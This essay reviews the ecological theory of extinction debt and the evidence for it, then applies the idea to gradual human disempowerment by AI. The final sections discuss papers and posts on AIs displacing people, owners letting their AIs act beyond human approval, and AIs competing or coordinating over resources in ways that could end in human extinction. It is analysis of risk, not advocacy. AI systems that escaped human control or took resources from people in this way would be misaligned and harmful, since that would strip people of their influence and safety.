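# Extinction debt as an analogy for delayed human disempowerment by AI

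## What is an extinction debt, and how does the 1994 model produce one?

An extinction debt is the set of species that still live in an area but are committed to extinction there by past habitat loss. Such species can look healthy, and even be common, for generations after the loss. In gradual disempowerment, humans would lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces their participation in them, without a sudden takeover. People might similarly keep their numbers and official positions after losing influence, meaning the ability to command resources or affect outcomes. How far the comparison holds depends on how extinction debts work in ecology.

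### Where the idea came from

Ecologists knew about the delay before they called it extinction debt. In 1972 Jared Diamond wrote about "relaxation times" on islands, where species are gradually lost until the number left fits the remaining habitat. This can be very slow. Islands that lost land at the end of the last ice age, about 10,000 years ago, still seem to be losing species. In 1992 Sean Nee and Robert May studied what habitat destruction does to competing species that share a patchy landscape. Surprisingly, they found that destruction hurt the stronger competitor first, and that the weaker one could become more common.

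In *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt*, a letter to *Nature*, Tilman, May, Lehman and colleagues (1994) combined the two ideas in a model with many species. They predicted that even moderate destruction would, over generations, eliminate the dominant competitor from the remaining habitat. They called the pending losses a debt because they occur long after the destruction that causes them. They also called the losses deterministic, meaning that average birth and death rates are enough to cause them, without a run of bad luck.

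The model depends on an extinction threshold, the amount of habitat loss beyond which a species declines to zero even if no more habitat is lost. A species past that threshold is part of the extinction debt, no matter how many individuals are still alive.

### Sites, seeds and a trade-off

The 1994 model divides a uniform habitat into sites that each have room for one adult plant. Adults die at a rate m, which frees their sites. They also produce seeds, and the colonisation rate c measures how effectively those seeds reach new sites. A share D of all the sites is permanently destroyed, and seeds that land there fail. The model tracks p, the share of all the original sites that a species occupies.

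The species form a strict ranking by competitive ability. When a seed of a better competitor lands on a site that a weaker species occupies, the better competitor takes the site at once, and the weaker species can never take it back. On those rules alone, the top species should end up with every site. Tilman's group had found a similar puzzle at Cedar Creek in Minnesota, where prairie plants competed strongly for only one resource, soil nitrogen. Standard theory predicted a monoculture of the best nitrogen competitors, the bluestem grasses. Bluestem did dominate the plots, but those plots were also the most diverse.

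Tilman's answer was the competition–colonisation trade-off, in which the species that win sites from others are the slowest to reach new ones. Bluestem puts so much energy into roots that it makes relatively few seeds, according to *Doomed to extinction*, India Environment Portal's account of his work. Because adults die, there are always vacant sites that bluestem has not yet reached, and faster colonisers survive by occupying them.

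The best competitor is the easiest species to analyse, because no other species affects it. Meyer (2018), in *Extinction debt repayment via timely habitat restoration*, writes the single-species equation as:

dp/dt = cp(1 − D − p) − mp

The first term is recruitment. Occupied sites send out seeds at a total rate cp, and a seed succeeds only if it lands on a site that is neither destroyed (D) nor already in the hands of its own species (p). The second term is death. The species holds steady when the two terms balance, so that c(1 − D − p) = m, which gives an equilibrium share of

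p = 1 − D − m/c

With no destruction, the dominant's equilibrium share of sites is 1 − m/c. Each percentage point of habitat destroyed lowers that share by one percentage point, so it reaches zero when D equals 1 − m/c, the share the species held before any destruction. A dominant that occupied 20% of an intact landscape therefore cannot survive the loss of 20% of it, even though 80% of the habitat remains.

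The dominant species dies out when the destroyed share of the landscape reaches the share it once occupied, because its seeds are wasted on destroyed sites just as they are on occupied ones. In the intact landscape, 20% of its seeds fall on sites its own kind already occupies, and the other 80% are just enough to replace the adults that die. The species can therefore lose at most a fifth of its seeds without declining. Once a fifth of the landscape is destroyed, the destroyed sites alone cause that much loss, and the species breaks even only as its own share approaches zero.

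The same arithmetic limits the claim, because "moderate" destruction is fatal only to a dominant species with a modest share of its habitat. Stevens, in the textbook chapter *Coexistence via competition, dispersal, and storage*, fits the model to an abandoned field where perennials end up with about 95% of the space. On those figures, the perennials would survive until 95% of the field had been destroyed.

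### A worked example

For the debt itself Stevens uses a community of five species. The death rate m is 0.04 a year for all of them, so an adult keeps its site for 25 years on average. The best competitor starts with 20% of the sites, which requires a colonisation rate c of 0.05 (since 1 − 0.04/0.05 = 0.20). Then a quarter of the habitat goes, so D = 0.25. That is five points past the threshold. With these numbers the equation becomes

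dp/dt = −0.0025p − 0.05p²

and its solution, starting from p = 0.20, is

1/p = 25e^(0.0025t) − 20

where t is in years. The species holds about 8.3% of sites after 100 years, 1.5% after 500 and 0.35% after 1,000. On a grid of 2,450 sites, the size that Tilman and his co-authors simulated, that last figure still comes to eight or nine living plants, forty average lifetimes after the damage. (Stevens leaves the starting share at 20%. If the destruction also killed the plants on the lost sites, the start would be 15%, which changes little: 7.0% after a century and 0.33% after a millennium.)

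The plants' death rate stays at 0.04 a year throughout, but habitat destruction lowers recruitment. In the intact landscape, each occupied site produces 0.04 successful new ones a year, which matches the deaths. Just after the destruction, that figure falls to 0.0275. It then rises slowly, because a thinning population wastes fewer seeds on sites it already occupies, but it can never exceed 0.0375, so there are always slightly too few new plants to replace those that die.

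The decline becomes harder to detect as it slows. The dominant species loses more than half of its sites in the first century, which a careful survey would catch. The loss then slows to only 0.25 per cent of its numbers each year, a rate at which the population takes about 277 years to halve. A botanist who arrived in year 300 could easily mistake it for a small, stable population.

The final rate of decline equals c multiplied by the distance between D and the threshold, so a species just past the threshold takes longest to die out. Destroying half the habitat instead of a quarter shortens the halving time to about 46 years. Meyer also finds slow decline near the threshold in a modified model, where colonisation becomes less efficient as a population thins out. She points out that the conditions that make a crossing hard to notice also leave the most time to restore habitat.

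The weaker species have their own thresholds. In Stevens's community, each species holds 20% of the habitat left by better competitors, which requires colonisation rates to rise steeply down the ranking. When destruction is severe enough to threaten a given species, every better competitor is already heading for extinction, so the formula 1 − m/c gives the threshold for each species.

| Competitive rank | Share of sites before destruction | Colonisation rate c | Destroyed share at which the species is lost |
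|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 20% | 0.050 | 20% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.078 | 49% |
| 3 | 13% | 0.122 | 67% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.191 | 79% |
| 5 (poorest) | 8% | 0.298 | 87% |

At D = 0.25, the debt is one species. The second-ranked species gains from the loss of the dominant one. Its equilibrium rises from 16% of the original sites to about 24%, making it the most common plant in the landscape. The table also shows a second prediction of the 1994 letter, that further destruction eliminates more species where the habitat is already badly broken up. It takes another 29 percentage points of destruction to get from the first loss to the second, but fewer than eight to get from the fourth to the fifth. Tilman similarly told India Environment Portal that losses rise sharply as destruction nears 60 to 80%.

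### Does the pattern of destruction matter?

Craig Loehle, an ecologist at Argonne National Laboratory, thought the 1994 letter's interpretation of its own equation was wrong. Loehle observes in *Habitat Destruction and the Extinction Debt Revisited* that D's only effect in the recruitment term is to make a fraction D of every species' seeds fail. The equation therefore describes a landscape where destroyed sites are scattered among living ones, within reach of every species' seeds, rather than a forest with one corner cleared. Loehle compares this landscape to a grassland dotted with large stones.

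His counterexample is a grid of 100 by 100 cells with a solid square, 30 cells on a side, destroyed in the middle. D is nominally 9%. But if seeds travel only to neighbouring cells, only plants in the 120 cells bordering the square lose any seeds, and they lose half. Averaged over the 9,100 surviving cells, reproduction falls by 0.66%. The equilibrium of Stevens's dominant would drop from 20% to about 12% of the surviving sites if the destroyed 9% were scattered, but would stay above 19% if it were a solid block.

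The objection holds for much real clearance, which comes in blocks. But Loehle did not conclude that the debt was an artefact. He thought the model suited forest broken up by roads and house lots, as well as pollution, or pesticides that kill pollinators, because these lower reproduction everywhere. For patchy, repeated killing of the kind caused by slash-and-burn farming, he moved the damage from D to the death rate m and got a worse result for the strong competitors. In Stevens's example, an extra death rate of only 0.01 a year would doom the dominant species.

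The published version, Loehle and Li's *Habitat Destruction and the Extinction Debt Revisited* (1996), went further in the same direction. It found that larger fragments, such as farm woodlots, violate the model's assumptions but still produce an extinction debt, because very rare species isolated in a fragment disappear one by one through chance. Loehle and Li expected losses to be rapid and to affect strong and weak competitors alike only when destruction was regional and eliminated whole types of habitat along with the species tied to them. They judged the extinction debt to be real and found it in three different models.

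Tilman and Lehman returned to the subject with Yin in *Habitat destruction, dispersal, and deterministic extinction in competitive communities* (1997), which ran to 29 pages in *The American Naturalist*, compared with two for the earlier paper in *Nature*. The title mentions dispersal, the focus of Loehle's objection, and still calls the extinctions deterministic. The two sides disagreed less than the word "error" in Loehle's manuscript suggests, since neither doubted that scattered destruction can commit a strong competitor to a slow extinction. But Loehle's grid shows that D can't be read directly off a map of cleared land, because the same cleared area can reduce recruitment by very different amounts.

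### Does the best competitor really go first?

The model's prediction about which species die out first has held up less well than its prediction of a delay. It relies on a trade-off between competitive ability and dispersal. In *Extinction debts and risks faced by abundant species*, McCarthy, Lindenmayer and Drechsler (1997) doubted both that good competitors are generally poor dispersers and that they are generally the most abundant species. Roughly as most conservationists would have expected before 1994, the vulnerable species in the fragmented landscapes they cited were rare ones and poor competitors.

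The takeover rule, which lets a seed displace an adult, is also a problem. Yu and Wilson, in *The competition-colonization trade-off is dead*, note that a seed cannot displace an adult tree. If newcomers have to wait for an adult to die and then compete for the gap, the trade-off alone is not enough for the species to coexist, and a model that cannot explain their coexistence is a poor guide to which of them will go extinct first.

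Stevens shows that the prediction can reverse. He uses a model by Stephen Pacala and Mark Rees in which a strong competitor takes time to push a weaker one off a site, so fast-growing species can reproduce before they lose it. When he makes eviction nearly instant and the dominant a poor coloniser, destroying 60% of the habitat eliminates the dominant, as in the 1994 model. When eviction is slow and both species colonise equally well, the dominant survives the destruction of 70%, and the early, fast-growing species is at risk instead. Much of the reversal comes from the dominant's colonisation rate, which is seven times as high in the second run. By the formula above, that raises its threshold from 60% to about 94%. The 1994 model puts the best competitors in danger because its trade-off assumes that they recruit slowly.

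### A narrow meaning and a broad one

The term "extinction debt" now has two meanings. According to Malanson's 2008 review, *Extinction debt*, the original concept combined a time lag between disturbance and extinction with the claim that strong competitors that colonise poorly go extinct first. Most later writers have kept only the time lag. For example, *Extinction debt and species credit in boreal forests* (Hanski, 2000) defines the debt as the number of species that past environmental damage is expected to eventually eliminate.

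The broad version requires only a threshold and something that keeps individuals or local populations going after the threshold has been crossed, such as long lives or a slow turnover of sites. Hanski's example was southern Finland, where intensive forestry had left a landscape that could no longer support viable populations of some forest species. Those species were still there when he wrote, and the only reason he gave was that regional extinction takes time.

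## How good is the evidence, and can a debt be cancelled?

Hanski counted Finnish forest species as part of an extinction debt while they were still alive. Such a claim is hard to test because it is a forecast, and by the time extinctions have confirmed it, the debt no longer exists. Most field evidence is therefore indirect. Ecologists look for places with more species than their present habitat should support, and they need a way to estimate that number.

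### Detecting extinctions that have not happened yet

One way to test for an extinction debt is to compare today's species with past habitat. If a meadow shrank fifty years ago and its number of species has not yet fallen to match, an old map should predict that number better than a new one. Krauss, Bommarco and colleagues (2010), in *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels*, tried this on 147 remnants of grassland in Estonia, Finland, Germany, Spain and Sweden. They measured each remnant, and the grassland within two kilometres of it, on recent aerial photographs and on older ones, mostly from the 1950s and 1960s. They surveyed the plants and butterflies, and analysed the 404 plant species and 76 butterfly species that specialise in grassland.

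For the plants, the past area of the remnant was the best predictor. It scored 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures the support for each variable across all the models, and none of the other three variables scored above 0.58. For the butterflies, present area scored 0.997 and no other variable reached 0.38. Krauss and his co-authors concluded that the plants still have an extinction debt, while most of the butterfly extinctions due from the habitat loss had probably happened within about 40 years. Lifespan would explain the difference, since most grassland plants are long-lived perennials. Generalist species, which can live elsewhere, showed no sign of a debt, as one would expect if the loss of grassland was the cause.

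The result is weaker than those scores suggest. When the team analysed each country separately, only Germany showed a faint indication of a plant debt. They attributed this to smaller samples, modest habitat losses in some regions, and the correlation between past and present area. The correlation is a general problem for this method, because remnants that were large in 1960 tend to be large now. Past area can also reflect something else that makes a site rich in species, such as good soil or centuries of grazing, and those extra species may be in no danger. The method also cannot distinguish a debt whose extinctions have already happened from one that never existed, so the butterfly result is consistent with either.

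Another approach compares damaged sites with less disturbed ones. The Swiss canton of Zürich has lost more than 90% of its wetland since 1850. Jamin, Peintinger and colleagues studied 55 of the remaining wetlands in *Evidence for a possible extinction debt in Swiss wetland specialist plants* (2020). They worked out how the number of species rises with area in the 27 wetlands that had lost less than half their area, then used that relationship to predict the number in the other 28, which had kept only 18% of their area on average. Those 28 held more species of long-lived specialist plants than predicted. Past area also helped to explain the numbers of those species, so two methods suggest a debt among them. Mosses and their relatives showed no debt.

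Shrunken sites could also have extra species because their habitat is better, so the Swiss team checked habitat quality. The comparison could instead understate the debt. Between 1950 and 2000, the wetland within two kilometres of the surveyed sites shrank by 77%, so even sites that kept their own area became more isolated. If those sites also carry a debt, they have more species than they can sustain, and using them as the baseline makes the debt at the shrunken sites look smaller than it is.

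The most direct method is to repeat an old survey and count the species that have disappeared. This shows how many of the expected extinctions have already happened, but the remainder is still a forecast. The result also depends on how thorough the first survey was, because a species it missed can disappear unnoticed. Visiting animals can inflate the later count. Near Manaus in Brazil, researchers recorded birds in isolated forest fragments for 14 years. Halley and Pimm (2023), in *The rate of species extinction in declining or fragmented ecological communities*, point out that one-hectare fragments still had more than ten species, although each could support only about 20 individual birds. Many of those birds must have lived partly elsewhere. Counting them as residents would make the fragments appear to have a large extinction debt, even if they had none.

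### How long does a debt last?

Few studies have followed a community through its relaxation, so researchers estimate its speed by fitting a model to before-and-after counts. Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues (2016) did the largest such study, *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups*. They found more than a hundred studies of extinction debt and could use 43, which gave 385 observations of mammals, birds, reptiles, invertebrates and plants. In almost every case, extinctions lagged behind the loss of habitat.

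The key quantity in their model is the average number of individuals per species before the loss:

n = ρA/S

where ρ is the density of individuals of all species together, A is the area of the remnant and S is the number of species at the start. The half-life of the debt, counted in generations, rises roughly with the square root of n. With four times as many individuals per species, a debt therefore lasts about twice as long. Invertebrates are the exception, with an exponent of 0.31 instead of about 0.5, but the team had the least confidence in those data.

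For birds in a remnant of 10 square kilometres, the model gives a half-life of 351 years, but the first extinction comes in under 10 years. A remnant a hundred times larger delays the first extinction only to year 32, while the half-life, by the same scaling, would grow to roughly 2,500 years. Losses are fast at first and then slow down. In Stevens's example the whole debt was one common species, but real communities contain many rare species, some of which die out soon.

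All of these times are calculated. The researchers call the starting number of species "usually the most problematic" of their inputs. Where a study did not report it, they assumed that each fragment had once held every species now found anywhere in the group of fragments. If no fragment ever held them all, this exaggerates the losses and makes relaxation look too fast. Leaving out species that have vanished from every fragment has the opposite effect. The researchers also had to use many densities and generation times from other places, and their model assumes that habitat loss is sudden, complete and permanent. The finding that debts last longer in larger remnants is much better supported than the figure of 351 years.

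A survey can also miss relaxation if it is done too early or too late. No species are missing before the first extinction, and the community has already settled after the last, so Halley and colleagues advise looking for relaxation only between those two dates.

### Null results and disputed forecasts

Some studies have found no extinction debt. In 2006, for example, Adriaens, Honnay and Hermy found none among plants in fragmented Belgian grasslands, although the habitat resembles some of the sites where Krauss and colleagues later reported one. The extinctions might already have happened, fragmentation might not have doomed any species, or the sample might have been too small to show a debt. Krauss and colleagues argue that studies of a single region have little chance of detecting a debt. Their own country-by-country results support this, but the argument also makes it easy to explain away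 any null result.

A larger dispute concerns forecasts based on the species–area relationship, the rule that larger areas hold more species. Forecasters often use this rule to estimate how many species the remaining habitat can hold, then count the rest as future extinctions. With the commonly used exponent of 0.25, this method implies that losing 90% of a habitat would eventually eliminate 44% of its species.

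Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued in 2011 that this method always overestimates extinctions. A surveyor records a species on finding one individual, but clearing land eliminates the species only when the last individual is gone, which usually takes a larger area. They preferred to count only the species whose entire range lies inside the cleared land. By that count, much of what forecasters had called a debt could be an error in the method.

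Rybicki and Hanski replied in 2013 that the stricter count can be too low, because a species can be doomed long before it loses its last patch of habitat. Both objections are sound. Takashina and Kusumoto (2026), in *Species Extinction Curves Under Emergent Spatiotemporal Land‐Use Processes*, applied both counts to simulated landscapes and got curves of opposite shapes. They write that ecologists still have no agreed method for predicting a debt. They also found that scattered clearance, which the 1994 model assumes, at first destroys the entire ranges of fewer species than clearing a single block of the same area, but that losses then rise more steeply. A low count of immediate extinctions therefore doesn't mean the eventual total will be small.

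The dispute matters most for regional and global forecasts. It matters less for the Zürich study, which compared separate wetlands that had each had time to adjust to their size, rather than running a curve backwards from a single large area.

### Why are recorded extinctions slowing down?

The records do not show extinctions speeding up, as one might expect them to if past habitat loss has left large debts around the world that are now falling due. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, counted 102 genera lost over the past 500 years, most of them mammals and birds. Among the thousands of genera of ray-finned fishes, they found four losses, or 0.08%. Their separate 2025 paper reported a slowdown among species as well.

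Two years earlier, Halley and Pimm had given a reason why a slow start might be misleading. They simulated Britain's birds, starting from about 130 million individuals of 217 species, and assumed that every species declines by 15.3% a decade. In the simulation, Britain loses only 1.3 species a decade for the first 50 years, because abundant species can shrink for a long time before they reach zero. Chance and conservation work could hide losses that small. Since 2000, Britain has regained more bird species through reintroduction than it has lost. But the simulated losses speed up, and half the species are gone by about 2500.

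This shows that a low extinction rate is compatible with a large debt, but not that the debt exists. The rate would also be low if conservation were working, or if the forecasts had been too pessimistic from the start. Records of completed extinctions aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Falling populations and habitat that is already below a species' threshold would be better evidence of a debt. The slowdown is still evidence against predictions of a visible surge by now.

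### Two field studies from 2026

Islands offer a much longer record. Seas have risen about 130 metres since the last ice age, cutting Greek hills off from the mainland and from each other. In *Who Is Paying the Extinction Debt?*, Michielsen, Hammoud and colleagues (2026) studied lizards and snakes on 163 islands. These reptiles rarely cross open water, so an island that loses a species seldom gets it back. After allowing for area and other differences, the team found fewer species on islands that had been isolated for longer. On the Greek mainland, up to six species of small lacertid lizard can share one area. Islands that were once joined to the mainland rarely have more than two, and those isolated since before the ice age ended almost never have more than one.

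The evidence is strongest for relaxation over thousands of years, though one assumption builds some loss over time into the data. The team reconstructed 47 of the 163 islands as they were before rising water split them up, and assumed that each had held every species now found on its fragments.

The evidence on which species die out is weaker. The survivors on an island tend to be more distantly related than chance would predict, perhaps because close relatives compete hardest. But this pattern was not significant in 79% of the communities, and the paper cautions against inferring a cause from it. Earlier work on the same islands found that sparse populations and habitat specialists usually disappeared first, which fits McCarthy's fragmented landscapes better than it fits the 1994 model.

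The other case is a single species, the Neuse River waterdog, a large salamander that lives in North Carolina streams for at least 18 years. Teitsworth, Hall and colleagues trapped for it at 176 sites over five winters for *Multiscale Threats Shape the Occurrence Dynamics of a Threatened Aquatic Salamander* (2026), and estimated how often it disappears from sites and how often it returns. It was more likely to disappear where habitat was poor, where more of the land upstream was built up, and in drought years. The team inferred a possible extinction debt around the growing cities of Raleigh and Durham.

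That inference is shaky. The share of sites occupied across the whole range barely changed, from 46.5% in the first winter to 45.4% in the last, and the team visited 68 of the sites in only one winter and just three in all five. The test is also odd. A population in debt should occupy more sites than current conditions can sustain, but Teitsworth's group treated occupancy below the sustainable level as a warning. In the urban Upper Neuse, the salamander occupied 25% of sites, below the sustainable level of 28%. In rural Fishing Creek it occupied 57%, above the sustainable 48%, which looks more like a debt on the usual definition. There is reasonably good evidence that drought and building threaten the salamander, but not that it has an extinction debt.

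### Cancelling a debt

A species in debt can still recover if people restore enough habitat in time. Losing a quarter of the habitat doomed Stevens's dominant plant, but in the 1994 model the plant recovers if all of that habitat returns. It takes about 35 years to get back to half its original share if the habitat returns in year 100, and about 400 years if the habitat returns in year 1,000.

To save the plant, restoration has to bring the destroyed share of habitat below the plant's threshold of 20%. If restoration reduces that share from 25% to 21%, the plant still dies out, although its final decline is five times slower. Reducing it to 19% saves the plant, but it survives at only 1% of sites, and a run of bad years could wipe it out.

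Stopping further destruction does not by itself cancel an extinction debt. Krauss and colleagues warn that maintaining the remaining grasslands will not prevent the delayed extinctions. In the simulation of British birds, species keep disappearing, though more slowly, after the overall decline in numbers stops. A new nature reserve that protects the remaining habitat without adding to it does not cancel the debt either.

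The 1994 model overstates the time available for restoration, because it assumes that a species can recover from any number above zero. In real populations, scattered survivors may fail to find mates or attract pollinators. In Meyer's modified model, a species below some critical population size keeps declining even if all its habitat returns, so in her 2018 paper she derives deadlines for restoration.

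In a variant of Stevens's example, colonisation falls to half its normal efficiency when the dominant plant holds 1% of sites, and follows a smooth curve above and below that point. The plant then holds about 14.5% of the intact landscape, and its critical share is about 5.5%. If a quarter of the habitat is destroyed, the plant falls to that critical share in roughly 90 years. On a grid of 2,450 sites, it would then take about another 220 years to dwindle to a single plant. During that time, restoring habitat alone could not save the species, though planting more of it might. This is an important complication for the comparison with human influence, because being present does not prove that recovery is still possible.

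Even a local extinction can sometimes be reversed. Eppinga, Pérez-Cárdenas and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space*, use a theoretical model in which species return once habitat recovers, with the same kind of delay as when they disappeared. But a species can return only if it survives elsewhere. For example, a plant that has vanished from one Swiss wetland may still grow in the next valley.

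"Doomed" in this literature therefore means doomed if conditions stay as they are. This makes forecasts of extinction debt hard to check, since a species that survives because people restored its habitat looks just like one that was never in danger.

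## How could people remain present after losing their influence for good?

Henry Gee, a palaeontologist and senior editor at *Nature*, applied extinction debt to humanity in *Humans Are Doomed to Go Extinct*, a 2021 essay for Scientific American. He suggested that *Homo sapiens* might already be "a dead species walking". His reasons, which did not involve AI, were that people have degraded their habitat, have too few children to replace themselves and vary very little genetically.

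Gee drew on the 1994 model's prediction that dominant species are the most at risk. In an interview for RNZ's *Why Homo sapiens are doomed to go extinct* (2021), he said that a small amount of habitat degradation is enough to condemn a dominant species, whatever anyone does. He misread the model, in which a small loss dooms only a species that held a small share of the landscape. Gee describes people as occupying more or less the whole planet, which would make them one of the hardest species to doom. People also spread quickly, whereas the dominant species in the model is in danger because it spreads slowly.

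Gee's point about births fits the model better, because the model's doomed plant also produces too few successors. But human birth rates might recover, unlike the plant's recruitment, which cannot recover while its sites are gone. *Human Extinction* (2025), a demographic paper, predicts extinction much sooner than Gee does because it treats a lasting recovery in fertility as implausible.

Gee expanded the argument in his 2025 book *The Decline and Fall of the Human Empire*, where he predicts extinction within 10,000 years. In the prologue, which The History Reader published as *Featured Excerpt*, he says humanity's fate was sealed between 50,000 and 25,000 years ago, when the last rival human species died out. This cause differs from habitat loss, and the human population has since grown to eight billion. He proposes colonising space as a remedy. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Decline and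 Fall of the Human Empire*, called the book unpersuasive, partly because small, isolated colonies would suffer from the inbreeding he warns about. Theartsdesk's review, *Henry Gee*, objected that humans are the first species to know what usually happens to species, which should improve their chances of avoiding it.

When Gee does mention AI, in *The life and death of the human species*, he lists an AI takeover with chance events such as asteroid strikes, separately from his own reasons for expecting human extinction. The comparison between extinction debt and disempowerment by AI therefore combines two separate literatures.

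Gee worries that a shrinking population will produce too few inventors. Adrian Woolfson, reviewing Gee's book in *Science*, saw AI as a source of hope because artificial general intelligence would "reduce the need for flesh-and-blood Einsteins" (quoted in Discovery Institute's *At a Science Journal*, 2025). In the argument about gradual disempowerment, that reduced need for people is the danger.

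### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) made that argument in a position paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. One of their examples is a state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits. Suppose it still holds elections.

Before AI, such a state had two kinds of reason to look after its citizens. The first was that they could vote. Kulveit and his co-authors count voting, along with consumer choice, as explicit control. The second was that the state depended on them to fund it through taxes on their wages and to staff its offices, hospitals and army. If it treated them badly enough, they could strike, leave or rebel. This second kind of control is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

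Once AI does most of the work, the state loses little revenue when its citizens are ill, badly educated or unemployed. It also no longer needs human police and soldiers, who might refuse an order. Elections continue, but the government has less reason to fear its citizens between them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts the conclusion but doubts that taxes matter so much. He recalls Mitt Romney's remarks about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax but could still vote. He thinks people are better protected by governments' need for workers and by their own ability to physically resist. Even dictators have had to keep their subjects alive and able to produce and fight. His version is harder to dismiss because many people who pay little tax today have secure rights, while no modern state has managed without workers.

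A government could try to hold back, for example by requiring human officials to take every important decision, but its offices would be slower and more expensive than its neighbours', and companies would move to places with fewer restrictions. A firm that keeps human managers when its rivals don't faces the same competitive pressure. People can lose influence without anyone wanting that to happen, because each organisation only has to prefer the cheaper or better option, and those that refuse it fall behind.

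Losses in one system also weaken the defences in the others. In the imaginary state, culture and the vote were supposed to protect people from economic losses, but those losses have weakened both. Voters might demand tighter control of AI companies, but those companies now supply the state's revenue, so restricting them would mean cutting public services. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. AI produces much of the news and entertainment that voters see, and gives the government more power over what they believe.

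None of this requires AI systems to disobey instructions or conspire. Mowshowitz thinks the economist Tyler Cowen missed this in his reply to the paper. Cowen asked when humans had ever been in control, and pointed out that a lone individual has always had almost no bargaining power against an organised society, yet society seldom organises against individuals. He thought AIs in China and America would be unlikely to collude, and expected checks and balances to last. Rivalry between AIs would make a conspiracy less likely, but Kulveit and his co-authors argue that rivalry is what pushes people out, so more of it would not protect them.

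Cowen's doubt is a stronger objection to another premise Mowshowitz adds, that people will not really own the AIs for long. Mowshowitz expects owners to let their AIs act on their own, because owners who insist on approving each decision will lose to those who don't. But owners would keep much of their influence if they could delegate daily decisions and still take back control when it mattered, as shareholders sometimes do with a company's managers.

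### Richer, with less say

Disempowerment can be relative, where people stay wealthy but control a shrinking share of what happens, or absolute, where they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich overall.

Growth could easily hide people's loss of economic influence. Suppose that people in an imaginary state start with 60% of its income, and that their income grows by 2% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%. After 30 years they are 81% richer, but their share has fallen to about 6%. Living standards would have risen every year, and a government that took credit for this might well be re-elected. Only the fall in people's share would show how much less of the economy's activity their spending directed.

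Relative disempowerment can become absolute if people need things that AI companies also want, such as land and energy. If competition for these made food two and a half times as expensive over the same 30 years, people's higher income would buy 28% less food than at the start. The figures are invented, but they show that a rising income is not enough to protect people when much richer buyers bid for the same necessities.

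### When would it be too late?

Kulveit and his co-authors call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible". The feedback that normally corrects bad government would no longer work. If voters in the imaginary state realised after 30 years what had happened, a strike would achieve little, because few of them would still be doing necessary work. A boycott would have little effect because their spending would be only 6% of the economy. They could elect a party that promised to restore human control, but its ministers would depend on AI systems to run the country and on AI profits to pay for it. The loss would also be global, so no unaffected country could help them.

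"Gradual Disempowerment" makes a strong case that recovery would be difficult, and a weaker one that it would be impossible. The paper proposes several countermeasures, including a progressive tax on AI revenue, human oversight of key decisions and AI delegates that represent people's interests. It also warns of states that live on AI profits, so a tax meant to pass those profits on to citizens would be a remedy only if citizens could still stop the government from keeping the money. Kulveit and his co-authors concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for halting the process. That reflects what people currently know how to do, whereas the extinction threshold in the 1994 model follows from birth and death rates.

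Their argument does not depend on a date, but others have suggested some. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time when people die from the time when they are "drawing dead", a poker term for a player who is still in the hand but cannot win whatever cards come. He quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who expected an irrecoverable loss of control within 1 to 5 years but human extinction only in 10 to 20, because robotics is difficult. Mowshowitz found this plausible, and thought the point of no return might already have passed with the release of the Chinese model r1.

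Davidad's forecast is the closest thing in the AI literature to an extinction debt, because it puts a gap of years between the event that settles the outcome and the outcome itself. His numbers are informal guesses. The ecologists' half-lives are also uncertain, but they come from a stated model that other researchers can check against species counts. Davidad made his forecast in early 2025, so the start of his range has already passed, and he named no observation that would show whether the event has happened.

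### Would people survive?

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops. Extinction would bring disenfranchisement with it, but people could also be disenfranchised and survive. Extinction would still become more likely, because people who care whether humanity continues now make many of the decisions, and disenfranchisement would remove that safeguard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that even the collapse of civilisation would not amount to extinction without some further mechanism to eliminate the survivors.

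Mowshowitz thinks people would be unlikely to survive disempowerment for long, because most of them could no longer produce enough to justify the resources that keep them alive. AIs competing with one another would find other uses for the land, energy and materials. He compares people's position to that of monkeys today, which checks and balances among humans do nothing to protect. Monkeys survive where humans choose to keep them, and humans can make that choice because they are not competing as hard as they could.

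Others expect a similar end. Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, treats the two risks as basically one issue, because both begin with AI that does everything better than people. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, wrote in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (January 2026) that he thought complete disempowerment and extinction could be "more likely than not". His estimate includes sudden takeovers as well as gradual ones, so it does not show how often a slow loss of influence would end in death.

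*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, also starts from the resources needed to preserve people but reaches the opposite conclusion. It notes that the species now under threat from humans tend to be those that are expensive to preserve, while factory-farmed animals suffer because they are useful. It argues that a superintelligent AI would gain nothing by exploiting people and could keep them comfortable with a tiny fraction of its resources. The AI would only have to care about them slightly, perhaps as a result of learning from human writing. Similarly, the essay argues, humans probably wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if they could save it easily and safely.

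In the discussion below the essay, the author gives extinction a probability of about 20%, a future in which humanity gets a large part of the universe's resources about 2%, and permanent disempowerment most of the rest. Critics there called the balance fragile, because people would die if the AIs cared a little less and would have some real power if the AIs cared a little more. One critic observed that a billionaire could give any stranger a few dollars without noticing, but doesn't. The author conceded that needing few resources to keep people alive helps "only up to a point", and that the AIs must actually want humanity to continue.

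The essay's claim is also weaker than it seems, because it predicts only that "the future of humanity" will survive, which need not include anyone now alive. It acknowledges that an especially stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. Some futures that the essay counts as survival would therefore include a period with no living humans.

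Much of the disagreement with Mowshowitz is about how the AIs would treat one another. The essay assumes they could coordinate well enough to stop their values from drifting, so a slight concern for people would last indefinitely. Mowshowitz assumes they would compete, and any AI that used resources on people would fall behind. But competition doesn't always reward the most ruthless. A reader of the essay pointed out that the head of a trillion-dollar company is usually less ruthless than a mid-level drug dealer. Another answered that this is because states enforce laws, which leaves open who would enforce laws among AIs.

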